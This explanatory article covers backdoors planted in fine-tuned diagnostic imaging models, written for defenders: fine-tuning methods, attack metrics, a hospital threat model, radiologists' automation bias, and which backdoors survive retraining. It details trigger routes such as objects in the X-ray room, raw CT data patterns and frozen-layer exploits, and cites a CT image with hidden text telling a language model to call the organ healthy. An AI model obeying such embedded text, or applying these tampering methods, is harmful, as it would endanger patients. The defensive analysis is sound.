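# Backdoors and tampered weights in fine-tuned diagnostic imaging models

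## What a fine-tuned diagnostic imaging model is and what a backdoor does to it

A diagnostic imaging model is a program that takes a medical image, such as a chest radiograph, and outputs a finding, such as whether a tumour or fracture is present. Most current models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions of learned numbers called weights. Few hospitals train these weights from scratch. They download a base network that someone else has trained on general or medical images, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of their own labelled scans. Fine-tuning saves money and labelling effort, but the finished model inherits much of its behaviour from a file made by someone outside the hospital.

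A backdoor is a fault that somebody has planted in a model. The model works normally except on images that carry a particular pattern, called the trigger. On those images, it outputs an answer the attacker chose in advance.

### From base network to classifier

A hypothetical hospital group wants software to flag pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. The group fine-tunes a public base network on 20,000 chest radiographs and tests the model on 2,000 others, of which 100 show a pneumothorax. The model flags 90 of the 100, a sensitivity of 90%. With so few positive images, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. In use, the model reads 50,000 studies a year. If 5% of them show a pneumothorax, there are 2,500 cases a year. At 90% sensitivity, the model should catch about 2,250 of them and miss about 250.

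Such a model has an encoder, which turns the image into a list of features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a score for pneumothorax. RAD-DINO, a public encoder for chest radiographs, has 86.6 million weights and reduces each image to 768 numbers. Each layer of an encoder works on the output of the layer before it. In the simplest kind of network, the first layer multiplies the incoming numbers a₀ by a matrix of weights w₁, adds constants b₁, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function φ, giving a₁ = φ(w₁a₀ + b₁). Later layers do the same with their own weights and constants. Over many rounds, training slightly adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the difference between the network's outputs and the correct labels.

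A team can choose how much of the model to retrain. Freezing the encoder takes the least computation, because its weights stay as downloaded and only the classifier learns. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier of this kind. With RAD-DINO and a single-layer classifier, the team trains fewer than two thousand numbers. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change, though often not by much. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) set the step size for the encoder a thousand times smaller than for the classifier, to preserve what the encoder had already learned.

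They compared freezing the encoder with full fine-tuning for pneumothorax, using eight public encoders. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. Guessing earns 0.5. The best encoder, Ark+, reached 0.964 frozen and 0.965 after full fine-tuning. SigLIP2, which its makers had trained on general images, rose from 0.871 to 0.895. A team with a good medical encoder may therefore see little reason to change its weights, and then anything its maker hid in them goes into clinical use unaltered. Full fine-tuning changes the weights, but some backdoors survive it.

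As a compromise, a team can keep the original weights fixed and train a small correction alongside them, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 768 by 768, it holds 589,824 numbers, while a correction of rank 8 needs only 12,288. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Vision Foundation Models for Atypical vs. Normal Mitosis* (2025) describes LoRA as performing about as well as full fine-tuning. That seems too generous for chest radiographs. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on three large adult datasets, and LoRA scored lower in every configuration, by 1.3 to 5.1 percentage points of AUROC. None of their base networks had originally been trained on medical images.

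Prompt learning suits models that have two encoders, one for images and one for text. To classify a scan, such a model compares the image's features with the features of a short phrase for each possible finding and picks the closest match. Because wording these phrases by hand is fiddly, prompt learning puts a small set of trainable numbers, called the prompt, in front of each class name. Training adjusts only the prompt and leaves both encoders frozen (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026, *BAPLe++*). The prompt is a small file that is easy to share and tamper with.

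Some teams do not adapt the image network. The report-checking tool in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) feeds the scores from a public chest X-ray classifier to a small language model, and the team trains only the language model.

### From the scanner to the worklist

When a technologist at the hospital group takes a chest radiograph, the X-ray machine sends the image in the standard DICOM format to a router, which forwards it to the picture archive (PACS), where radiologists open it. The model runs on a separate server, in the building or in the cloud. AuntMinnieEurope's *How to integrate AI into radiology workflow* describes two ways to get the image to the model. A radiologist can request an analysis, which keeps a person in control but takes longer, or the system can send every examination automatically before anyone reads it. Only the automatic route makes much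 sense for an urgent finding like pneumothorax.

The model's result is then sent back to the archive. Under UK guidance, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. releases guidance on integrating AI into radiology workflow*, it should be there before the radiologist starts on the image. A technical profile from IHE (2020), a body that writes rules for connecting hospital systems, describes how those systems request and manage such analyses. IHE also covers changes to a study's priority on the reading worklist, so a positive flag can move the patient up the queue.

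After a negative result, the study keeps its ordinary place in the queue while flagged studies move ahead of it, and the radiologist who opens it may already see "no pneumothorax" on the screen. A backdoor that turns positives into negatives therefore causes harm through delay and false reassurance, even though a human still reads every image.

### Where the idea came from

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the modern backdoor. It examined the risk to a user who pays an outside firm to train a network, or who downloads one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists its attack as the first backdoor poisoning attack, but notes that another group published a variant with blended-in triggers at about the same time.

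In a thought experiment, an attacker runs two networks side by side, a normal classifier and a trigger detector that overrules it whenever the trigger appears. But the user fixes the network's design, which leaves nowhere to put the detector, so the network's ordinary weights would have to do both jobs.

The first test of the backdoor used a network that recognises handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in one corner as the trigger. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the tampered networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an untampered network, and they produced the attacker's chosen label on at least 99.91% of triggered images. The second test used a detector of American road signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The tampered detector labelled more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit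 signs. With a yellow square sticker as the trigger, its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the untampered detector. The researchers also put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer of the road-sign networks that became active only when the trigger was present. The networks' ordinary weights had come to implement the detector from the thought experiment.

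Their attacker worked mainly by poisoning, which means adding altered images with false labels to the training set. Poisoning can also make a model worse overall without creating a backdoor, and NIST points out that ordinary performance figures usually reveal this. An attacker who controls the training process can also set the weights directly, without altering any images. A backdoor made either way fits the definition that Khan and colleagues give. Let f be the model, x an image with true label y, and x′ the same image with the trigger added. A backdoored model satisfies f(x) = y on clean images, apart from its ordinary errors, and f(x′) = t on triggered ones, where t is the target class.

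The obvious target class for a backdoor in the hospital group's model is "no pneumothorax". The group's 2,000 test images contain no trigger, so a well-made backdoor would leave the measured sensitivity at about 90%.

### Three rates, and why one of them misleads

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly:

clean accuracy = (number of images with f(x) = y) ÷ (number of images)

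Accuracy is a weak measure for a rare finding. On the hospital group's test set, a program that always returned "no pneumothorax" would be 95% accurate.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that receive the target class:

attack success rate = (number of images with f(x′) = t) ÷ (number of images)

This sounds like what one wants to know, but it also counts images that belonged to the target class all along. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, therefore report a stricter flip rate as well. It leaves out images whose true label is the target class, and it gives credit only when the trigger changes the answer:

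flip rate = (number of images with y ≠ t, f(x) ≠ t and f(x′) = t) ÷ (number of images with y ≠ t)

An example with ten radiographs is enough to show the difference. Seven are normal and three show a pneumothorax. The model misses one of the three even without a trigger. We then add a trigger that has no effect.

| Radiographs | Truth | Output without trigger | Output with trigger | Counted as attack success | Counted as flip |
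|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | normal | no pneumothorax | no pneumothorax | 7 | excluded |
| 2 | pneumothorax | pneumothorax | pneumothorax | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | pneumothorax | no pneumothorax | no pneumothorax | 1 | 0 |

The attack success rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%, but the flip rate is 0 out of 3. The attack success rate would be even more misleading on the hospital group's own test set, where a useless trigger would score 95.5% if the model raised no false alarms.

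Published results show the same gap. Jin and colleagues tested an older attack on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients, with "no tumor" as the target class. On one type of network, the attack success rate was 57% but the flip rate was 1.9%. Nearly all of the apparent success came from slides that had no tumor or that the model was already getting wrong. In the same comparison, their own attack had a success rate of 92% and a flip rate of 72%, so it was a working backdoor by either measure. The 2017 road-sign figure doesn't have this problem because every image it counts was originally a stop sign.

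The flip rate cannot exceed the model's sensitivity, because its denominator includes positives that the model already misses. For the hospital group, a perfect trigger would flip the 90 of 100 positive test images that the model detects, giving a flip rate of 90%.

### Faults that are not backdoors

An attacker can also make an untampered model give a wrong answer by altering the image, which NIST calls evasion. The attacker calculates a change, often too faint for a person to notice, that moves the model's output into another class. To do this, the attacker usually needs either the model's weights or the ability to query it repeatedly, typically fewer than 1,000 times with recent methods. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in non-malicious models. They expected backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed, because networks are meant to recognise particular features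 of an image and act on them.

Researchers have found single faint patterns that cause untampered networks to make errors on most images, even across different network designs. So a pattern that flips many answers does not prove that somebody altered the weights. Testing the same pattern on an untampered network trained for the same job provides a useful control. In one of the road-sign experiments, the yellow square cut the untampered detector's accuracy from 90% to 82%, and the tampered detector's from 86% to 1.3%.

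Forged scans are a different problem, because the image itself is false and the model may read it correctly. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. Before they knew the study's purpose, 41% of the radiologists noticed the AI-made images. Hall (2026) gives the count as seven of the 17 in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*. Once the radiologists knew that fakes were present, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average, and years of experience made no difference.

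RSNA reports two remedies, invisible watermarks and cryptographic signatures attached when the technologist takes the image. A signature would expose a trigger added to the file later, but not one that was physically in front of the detector, as the Post-it was. It also does not protect against altered weights.

Shortcut learning is the fault that most resembles a backdoor, but it arises by accident. The model learns a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany the diagnosis in the training images, instead of the disease. For example, if a single portable scanner took most of the positive images, the model may learn to treat that scanner's characteristic noise as evidence of pneumothorax. Li and colleagues document another shortcut, the chest tube, a drain that doctors insert to treat pneumothorax. In their dataset, 74% of the images with a pneumothorax showed a tube, against 11% of those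 without. Among the smallest pneumothoraces, one frozen encoder (MedImageInsights) found 97% of the cases with a tube, but all eight frozen encoders did no better than guessing on the cases without one. Full fine-tuning raised MedImageInsights to 72% on the cases without a tube, which is still poor performance on patients who have not yet been treated.

A chest tube acts much like a trigger in this model, but nobody planted it. NIST cites work arguing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. In practice, the chest-tube shortcut is much easier to find than a backdoor. Tubes are visible and common, so the hospital group can sort its 100 positive test images by whether they show one and compare the model's sensitivity on the two sets. It cannot run this test for a backdoor because it does not know the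 trigger and none of the images contains it.

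## Working out who could alter the weights and which patients would be harmed

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what each attacker can reach, what they would gain and who would be hurt. For an attacker to harm a patient through a backdoor, somebody must put the backdoor into the model, and somebody must later get the trigger onto the patient's image. Experiments usually assume the second step, because the researchers add the trigger to the test images themselves. Khan and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can apply the trigger while the model is in use. A hospital should not make that assumption. For each entry in its threat model, it should record how the trigger would get onto the image, even if the answer is that nobody knows.

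### From the public checkpoint to the hospital's own staff

The table does this for the hospital group's pneumothorax model, on the assumption that the attacker wants "no pneumothorax" as the target class.

| Point in the chain | Access an attacker needs | What it yields | How the trigger would reach an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public checkpoint | The maker's training run, or the account that publishes the file | A backdoor in every model built on the file, if it survives fine-tuning | Needs an accomplice, a second break-in, or a feature that some images already have |
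| Training data | A job or login that lets someone add images or labels | A backdoor in any model trained on that collection | Easy for imaging staff, hard for an outside data supplier |
| Outsourced fine-tuning | Employment at the contractor, or a break-in there | Full control of the weights and of the contractor's test results | Needs separate access, unless the contractor also runs the model |
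| Shared prompt or adapter | An account on a public repository and a user who downloads the file | A backdoor in a small file, with the base network untouched | As for a public checkpoint |
| Update channel | The vendor's release system | A tampered model at every customer, after each has finished testing | The update may include the software that prepares images, which could add the trigger |
| Inference server | Administrator rights on the machine that runs the model | Control of weights, incoming images and results | On the server itself, though the attacker hardly needs a trigger there |
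| Insider | An ordinary staff login or a place in the X-ray room | Depends on the job: labels, files or images | By editing the file or placing an object in the field of view |

A contractor who fine-tunes the model can alter its weights with very little oversight. *StealthMark* (2026), a paper on proving ownership of medical models, describes a typical division of labour in which doctors label the images and judge the finished model, while AI developers design and train it. The doctors see only the model's answers on ordinary images, and a backdoor does not change those answers. Khan and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which a user sends clean, correctly labelled images to a service and gets back a prompt with a backdoor in it. Inspecting the user's images would not reveal the backdoor.

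Anyone who can replace the weights on an inference server can probably change the results directly, so a backdoor there is almost redundant. If hospitals share a server, a break-in could affect every hospital that uses it. In NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot*, for example, hospitals in two imaging networks send images to a central platform, which forwards them to vendors' products and collects the results, at first only in test mode.

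There is good evidence that insiders misuse their access to patient records. *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that NHS trusts have investigated 2,914 patient data breaches since 2021 and referred 409 of them to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. That count may include careless breaches as well as malicious ones. In a clearer case, the ICO cautioned a former health professional who had deliberately misused medical information and offered to disclose it for money (ICO, 2026). Tampering with a model takes more skill than looking up a record and has no obvious buyer, so a hospital can't use these cases to estimate how many of its staff would try it.

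The table shows that an attacker would usually struggle to both plant a backdoor and mark the images that trigger it. The people best placed to plant one, such as whoever publishes a checkpoint, usually work far from any patient, and technologists and others who can mark an image usually cannot change the weights.

### How a trigger could reach a patient's image

Someone in the X-ray room could put an object in front of the detector, as Gu and colleagues put a Post-it on a stop sign. Someone with access to the router or the picture archive could edit the file. In *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, Yang, Chen and colleagues targeted an earlier stage, the raw measurements that a CT scanner records before a computer turns them into a picture.

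The researchers calculated a pattern to add to the raw data that would change the diagnosis without visibly degrading the image, then trained a classifier on data containing it. The classifier gave the attacker's answer on 98.4% of triggered images and the right answer on 99.2% of clean ones, compared with 99.8% for an untampered classifier. A cruder patch in the raw data worked about as well but damaged the image more, scoring 0.62 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.98 for the calculated pattern. The data covered only 160 people, and the researchers split it at random by image, so images of the same person may have landed in both the training and the test set, which would inflate the accuracy figures. They conclude that a hacker needs access only to the scanner, but the attack also requires a classifier that already contains the backdoor.

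An attacker can avoid having to add a trigger to images by choosing one that some images already contain, such as an uncommon implant or one clinic's style of marker. But a feature common enough to harm many patients will also appear in ordinary test images, where the hospital group could check for it as it could for chest tubes. Rarer features are safer for the attacker. If a tenth of patients have the feature, about ten of the group's 100 positive test images will show it, which is too few to tell a sensitivity of 90% from one of 70%.

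### Eight hypothetical attacks

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and built eight scenarios from them for *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a threat model for the whole of health care published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in January 2026. Their framework is analytical, and they ran no experiments of their own. In Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi says that the cases are hypothetical and that he is not suggesting such attacks are happening.

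Three of the scenarios involve medical images:

- **A1:** An insider with access to the picture archive slips 250 to 300 altered images into the million on which a pneumonia model retrains. The model begins to miss pneumonia in one demographic group. Here the patient's own characteristics act as the trigger, so nobody has to add one.
- **B1:** Between 20 and 50 institutions train a pathology classifier together by exchanging model updates instead of images, a method called federated learning. One of them sends tampered updates, and the shared model misclassifies rare cancers at every site.
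- **D1:** A state, a competitor or a rogue employee poisons a medical base network while its vendor is training it. Between 50 and 200 institutions inherit the backdoor.

The other five are about a language model that recommends drugs (A2), an operating-room scheduler (A3), an AI note-taker misled by hundreds of hired patients (B2), organ allocation (C1) and rationing intensive care in a crisis (C2).

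This is useful as a checklist because each scenario specifies an attacker, a route, a target and a likely effect, but it is much weaker as an estimate of risk. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for three. They rate none as high, which they reserve for scenarios directly supported by relevant health-care experiments. The times to detection, 6 to 12 months for A1 and over a year for B1 and D1, are expert judgement.

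The evidence on imaging is also thinner than the paper's summary suggests. The main reference for attacks on radiology and pathology networks is a later version of *BadNets*, which studied digits and road signs. The main reference for vision transformers, a newer network design, is a 2018 paper that predates them. A supplement lists further references. D1 also goes beyond the paper's own threat model, which assumes attackers have no access to training infrastructure. D1 may still be the most worrying scenario. Abtahi and colleagues point to SolarWinds, where intruders got into a software vendor's build process and reached thousands of its customers. They also note that a hospital building its own model is still exposed, because it will normally start from someone else's base network.

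### What is particular to clinical imaging

Several features that supposedly make medicine a special case are common elsewhere. In most fields that use fine-tuning, including those that build on language models, many products are built from a few base networks. Small labelled datasets are normal wherever labelling needs an expert, as in industrial inspection. Small datasets also seem to make tampering easier to detect statistically, although Abtahi and colleagues argue that they help an attacker evade detection. A set of 250 altered images makes up 2.5% of 10,000 images but only 0.025% of a million, and the larger share should be easier to spot, though this comparison doesn't show how many altered images an attacker needs. Small datasets do hurt the defender, who has fewer clean images left for testing.

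Standardised images are closer to being specific to medical imaging. Chest radiographs come in a few standard views, and most carry a letter marking the patient's left or right side, sometimes with other text burned into the pixels. Radiologists expect small marks near the edge of the picture, so a trigger shaped like one would attract less notice than a sticker on a road sign. Passport photographs and scanned cheques are just as standardised, but people don't expect stray letters on a passport photograph. Text in an image can also mislead an untampered model. Behrends's *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* describes a CT image with hidden text that instructs a language model to ignore the pathology and call the organ healthy.

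An attack is hard to detect statistically when the disease is rare. The hospital group expects to miss about 250 of 2,500 pneumothoraces a year. In most years, chance would move that number up or down by as much as about 30 (the standard deviation is √(2,500 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 15), so an attacker who hid 25 extra cases a year would stay within that range. The group is also unsure how many cases it normally misses, because a true sensitivity between 83% and 94% would mean anywhere from 150 to 425 misses a year. Fraud investigators and baggage screeners also look for rare events, but they usually learn what they missed sooner than the hospital group, which can wait months.

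Privacy law can make it somewhat harder to detect a backdoor that harms a few patients at each of many hospitals, because detecting it requires pooling cases across them. Abtahi and colleagues call this a legal paradox in their discussion of scenario B2, but acknowledge that US and European law both allow such analysis for health-care operations and legitimate security purposes. They describe the remaining difficulties as operational hurdles, and say that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because of the compliance risk.

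Clinical outputs, like a self-driving car's, also change what happens to people, sometimes irreversibly. But in medicine a professional usually decides whether to act on the output, so the harm depends heavily on how the hospital uses the model.

### Triage, second reading and autonomous reading

In triage, a planted negative delays the patient's diagnosis, and how much that matters depends on the disease. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that AI did not make diagnosis faster in an NHS trial with more than 93,000 X-rays. If a correct flag saves no time, withholding it should cause little delay. That is somewhat reassuring for lung cancer, where the wait runs to weeks, but much less so for a pneumothorax, where a few hours can matter.

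Some breast screening programmes have two people read each mammogram independently, with a further review, called arbitration, if they disagree. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist. Cancer detection was maintained, and arbitration rose by 38%. If a backdoor made the AI hide cancers, the patient would have only one reliable reader. That radiologist could still send a suspected cancer to arbitration, but nobody would catch a cancer the radiologist missed.

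If the hospital group let its model sign off negative studies without human review, it would remove the remaining safeguard. Each time a trigger made the model miss a pneumothorax, the group would issue a false negative report.

*Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of AI on chest X-rays, lists an unnecessary CT scan, with its radiation, among the possible results of a false alarm, and at worst a chest tube for a pneumothorax that isn't there. In triage, false alarms also push urgent patients down the list. A false alarm makes people look at the image again, so a planted one would probably come to light sooner than a planted false negative, which gives them a reason not to look.

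False alarms may also offer the clearer financial motive. In The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, the radiology researcher Mickael Tordjman warns of lawsuits based on fabricated fractures. But a fraudster would need an X-ray that supports the claim, and could forge one without tampering with the model.

### Whether radiologists catch a wrong answer

Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, makes radiologists less likely to catch a planted "no pneumothorax", even if they read every image. The closest evidence for the hospital group comes from Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs four times, once alone and three times with results they believed came from AI. The researchers had chosen these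 results themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

Four of the wrong results called a lung cancer normal. The five radiologists in the analysis missed 2.7% of these cancers when reading alone. When shown the wrong result, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented it. They did best when the supposed AI drew a box around suspicious areas on the images it called abnormal. The experiment was very small, with four images and five readers, and the 95% interval for the 33.0% figure runs from 21.5% to 46.9%.

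A commercial product had a similar effect on mammography readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study of ten readers and 60 cases. On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Inexperience probably doesn't explain the drop. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment and gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

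The most dramatic figures, which need more caution, come from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with help from a supposed AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the system suggested it and 19.8% when it suggested a wrong one. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare results after correct and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how much worse a wrong suggestion is than none. A rating can also be one category off without the radiologist missing a cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated.

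Some studies found less harm from wrong AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading radiographs gave an answer before they saw the AI's and could then change it. Wrong AI feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. Committing to an answer first may protect readers. In the double-reading study, second readers were more sceptical of AI than of colleagues. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if it came from AI as if it came from a colleague.

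The evidence on false alarms conflicts. Bernstein and colleagues found that wrong "abnormal" results raised the radiologists' false-positive rate from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. But in the study AuntMinnie reports, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on images where the AI raised a false alarm. The product marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so readers may have learned to dismiss its marks. False negatives did harm in both experiments, which is a reason to treat tampering that hides findings as more dangerous than tampering that causes false alarms.

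If a trigger hid 100 pneumothoraces from the hospital group's model, and the group's radiologists behaved like those in the chest radiograph experiment, they would miss 21 to 33 of the 100, compared with about three without AI. If the model read the radiographs autonomously, all 100 would be missed.

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening had a sensitivity of 80.5%, against 73.8% for standard double reading, with the same specificity. Results like these give radiologists good reason to trust the software, so they are likely to check its wrong answers less closely.

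### The record so far and the argument over likelihood

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a backdoor in a clinical imaging product. The closest claim is in AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, an unsigned page about manipulated chest X-rays at an NHS trust. The story should not count as a known incident, because the page names neither the trust nor the vendor, and no health authority or established news outlet seems to have confirmed it. Also, the story describes an attacker changing images rather than weights.

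The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence of safety, because hospitals rarely look for backdoors, and when a backdoor hides a pneumothorax, the error looks like any other missed diagnosis. But the possibility of undetected attacks is not evidence that they are happening, since the same possibility exists for any harm that leaves no trace.

Sceptics can point to attacks that certainly do happen. Keen, in *Radiology vs. ransomware*, reports FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in US health care in 2025, more than in any other critical sector. In the EU, ransomware accounted for an estimated 71% of the incidents that disrupted patient care in 2024. Keen also quotes Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of an imaging informatics society, as saying that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. (He adds that such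 attacks have grown exponentially since 2000, which is hard to square with having no data.)

Ransomware also makes more business sense for a criminal, who can lock a hospital's systems and demand payment at once. One phishing email can be enough. Behrends mentions one that put a county's health service back on pen and paper for months. A backdoor takes machine-learning skill, two kinds of access and a long wait, and it is unclear who would pay an attacker to make a model miss pneumothoraces. Abtahi and colleagues suggest sabotage, ideology, competition and personal gain as motives, but cite no case of anyone acting on them in this way. They estimate that scenario B2 would cost $20,000 to $200,000 for 200 to 500 hired patients over 12 to 18 months, but it is one of the scenarios in which they have low confidence.

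Ordinary error is more common still. Bernstein and colleagues cite a review that puts the sensitivity of AI for chest X-ray abnormalities at 87%, which means it misses 13 of every 100 positive cases. To double the hospital group's ordinary misses, an attacker would have to get the trigger onto about 250 images a year that the model would otherwise have flagged. The sceptics seem right that a single hospital should spend more of its budget on guarding against ransomware and ordinary error.

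Their argument is weaker for whoever publishes a base network, ships updates or runs a shared platform, because one intrusion there could reach many hospitals. A state preparing for a conflict would also not need a ransom to make an attack worthwhile. An attacker can choose which patients to harm, whereas ordinary errors affect whichever patients have difficult images. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that guidance issued in November 2025 by a working group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US coalition of more than 400 organisations, names model poisoning as a threat that needs its own incident response. The guidance suggests that people who know the sector are concerned, but it is not evidence that an attack has happened.

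Nobody has a defensible estimate of the probability of a backdoor, but the hospital group can still rank the entries in its threat model by how many patients each could affect and how easily its trigger could reach the model. The base network and the update channel belong near the top because a single compromise could affect every patient whose images the model analyzes. A technologist with a grudge belongs near the bottom, unless that person also supplies training images.

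## Choosing a base network: which hidden backdoors survive fine-tuning

The hospital group will fine-tune its downloaded base network on 20,000 clean chest radiographs. This may well remove any backdoor planted in the network, particularly if every weight can change. But a backdoor can survive if it sits in layers that the user leaves frozen or relies on the same features as the new task. In two attacks published in 2026, the backdoor does nothing until the user adapts the network.

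### Why clean training often erases a backdoor

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training images. One can define a second loss for the backdoor, which is low when triggered images receive the target class. The hospital group can't calculate this second loss, because it doesn't know the trigger, but every training step changes it anyway. For a small step of size η:

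change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (g₁ · g₂)

Here g₁ is the gradient of the ordinary loss, a list of how quickly that loss rises as each weight increases, and g₂ is the same list for the backdoor loss. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If it is negative, the step raises the backdoor loss and so weakens the backdoor. If it is close to zero, the step barely affects the backdoor, and if it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor.

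*BadCLIP++* (2026), which studies networks that pair images with text, derives a bound and concludes that clean fine-tuning does not reduce the attack success rate if the two gradients align and the steps are small enough. Li and colleagues used very small steps for the encoders in their chest radiograph comparison.

Thousands of fine-tuning steps tend to overwrite an ordinary backdoor, because nothing in the new task maintains the link between trigger and target class. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) relates this to catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose an old skill while it learns a new one.

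How well fine-tuning removes a backdoor varies widely. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted several backdoors in networks trained on ImageNet, a public collection of over a million everyday photographs, then fine-tuned the networks on a clean sample equal to 1% of the data. On ResNet-50, a widely used network, the success rate of a simple patch trigger fell from 99.1% to 0.7%, but a trigger blended faintly into the whole image still worked 99.9% of the time. Removing the patch backdoor also cut the network's accuracy from 76.5% to 52.5%. The success rate of another backdoor fell to 3.0% on the smaller ResNet-18 but stayed at 99.8% on ResNet-50, so the type of trigger alone does not predict whether a backdoor will survive.

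A more drastic option is distillation, training a fresh network to imitate the downloaded one's answers on clean images. The fresh network starts without the tampered weights and is never trained on images containing the trigger. Lee and colleagues tested four conventional backdoors, and distillation reduced the success rate of each to below 1%. They then built a backdoor that survives distillation. Its trigger is a pattern that some clean photographs already contain, so the fresh network learns the tampered answers from those photographs. Its success rate after distillation was between 94.8% and 99.0%.

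The internal measurements fit this explanation. Lee and colleagues identified the channels, or feature detectors, that contributed most to each backdoor and checked how much the network used them on 20,000 clean images. The channels for the conventional backdoors ranked in the bottom quarter, while those for the persistent one ranked between the 28th and 79th percentiles, so the network was using the latter for its normal work. The persistent backdoor disappeared when the researchers left the target class out of the distillation images. The hospital group can't do that, because the most likely target class, "no pneumothorax", is also by far the most common label in its data.

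Heavier retraining can also weaken abilities the user wants to keep. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), three methods of clean retraining cut one network's accuracy on 100 kinds of everyday object from 63.8% to between 40.8% and 52.4%. This loss matters less to a hospital that needs only a pneumothorax score than to one that wants a single encoder for many tasks.

### Frozen layers and small corrections

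*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes Latent Backdoor, an early attack designed to pass from a base network to the models built on it. The researchers tested it on digits, road signs, faces and irises. The attacker publishes a base network and never touches the user's data or training. The planted rule points to a class that the network does not yet have, so testing the network's existing answers cannot reveal it. The rule takes effect when a user adds that class. In one test, the researchers used 16 smartphone photographs to plant a rule about American stop signs in a network trained on German road signs. After a simulated user adapted the network to American signs, it labelled every sign bearing the trigger a stop sign.

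This attack depends on the user leaving certain layers frozen. The researchers planted the backdoor at the fourteenth layer of a 16-layer face recognition network. Its success rate, which Jin and colleagues give as 99%, fell to 0% when the user retrained any earlier layer. Yao and colleagues point out that publishers often recommend which layers to freeze, and that tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time suggested training only the last layer. An attacker who publishes a network can recommend the settings that protect the backdoor, so a hospital should decide for itself which layers to train.

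Yao and colleagues warned that retraining all layers on a small dataset would reduce accuracy, and it did in their own tests. The loss seems smaller for chest radiographs, since full fine-tuning did not hurt Ark+ or SigLIP2 in Li and colleagues' comparison. A compromise is to freeze only the earliest layers. *MedImageInsight* (2024) did this when fine-tuning its medical encoder on a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. Yao and colleagues could not plant an effective backdoor much earlier in their networks, although they expected that an attacker with more data and computing power might.

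Freezing the whole encoder makes the attacker's job much easier. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) considers two attackers: the encoder's maker, and a third party who downloads a clean encoder, tampers with it and republishes it. Neither needs access to the user's images. The tampered encoder gives a triggered image almost the same features as an image of the target class. A classifier that uses only those features will give both images the same label, even if its own training data is clean.

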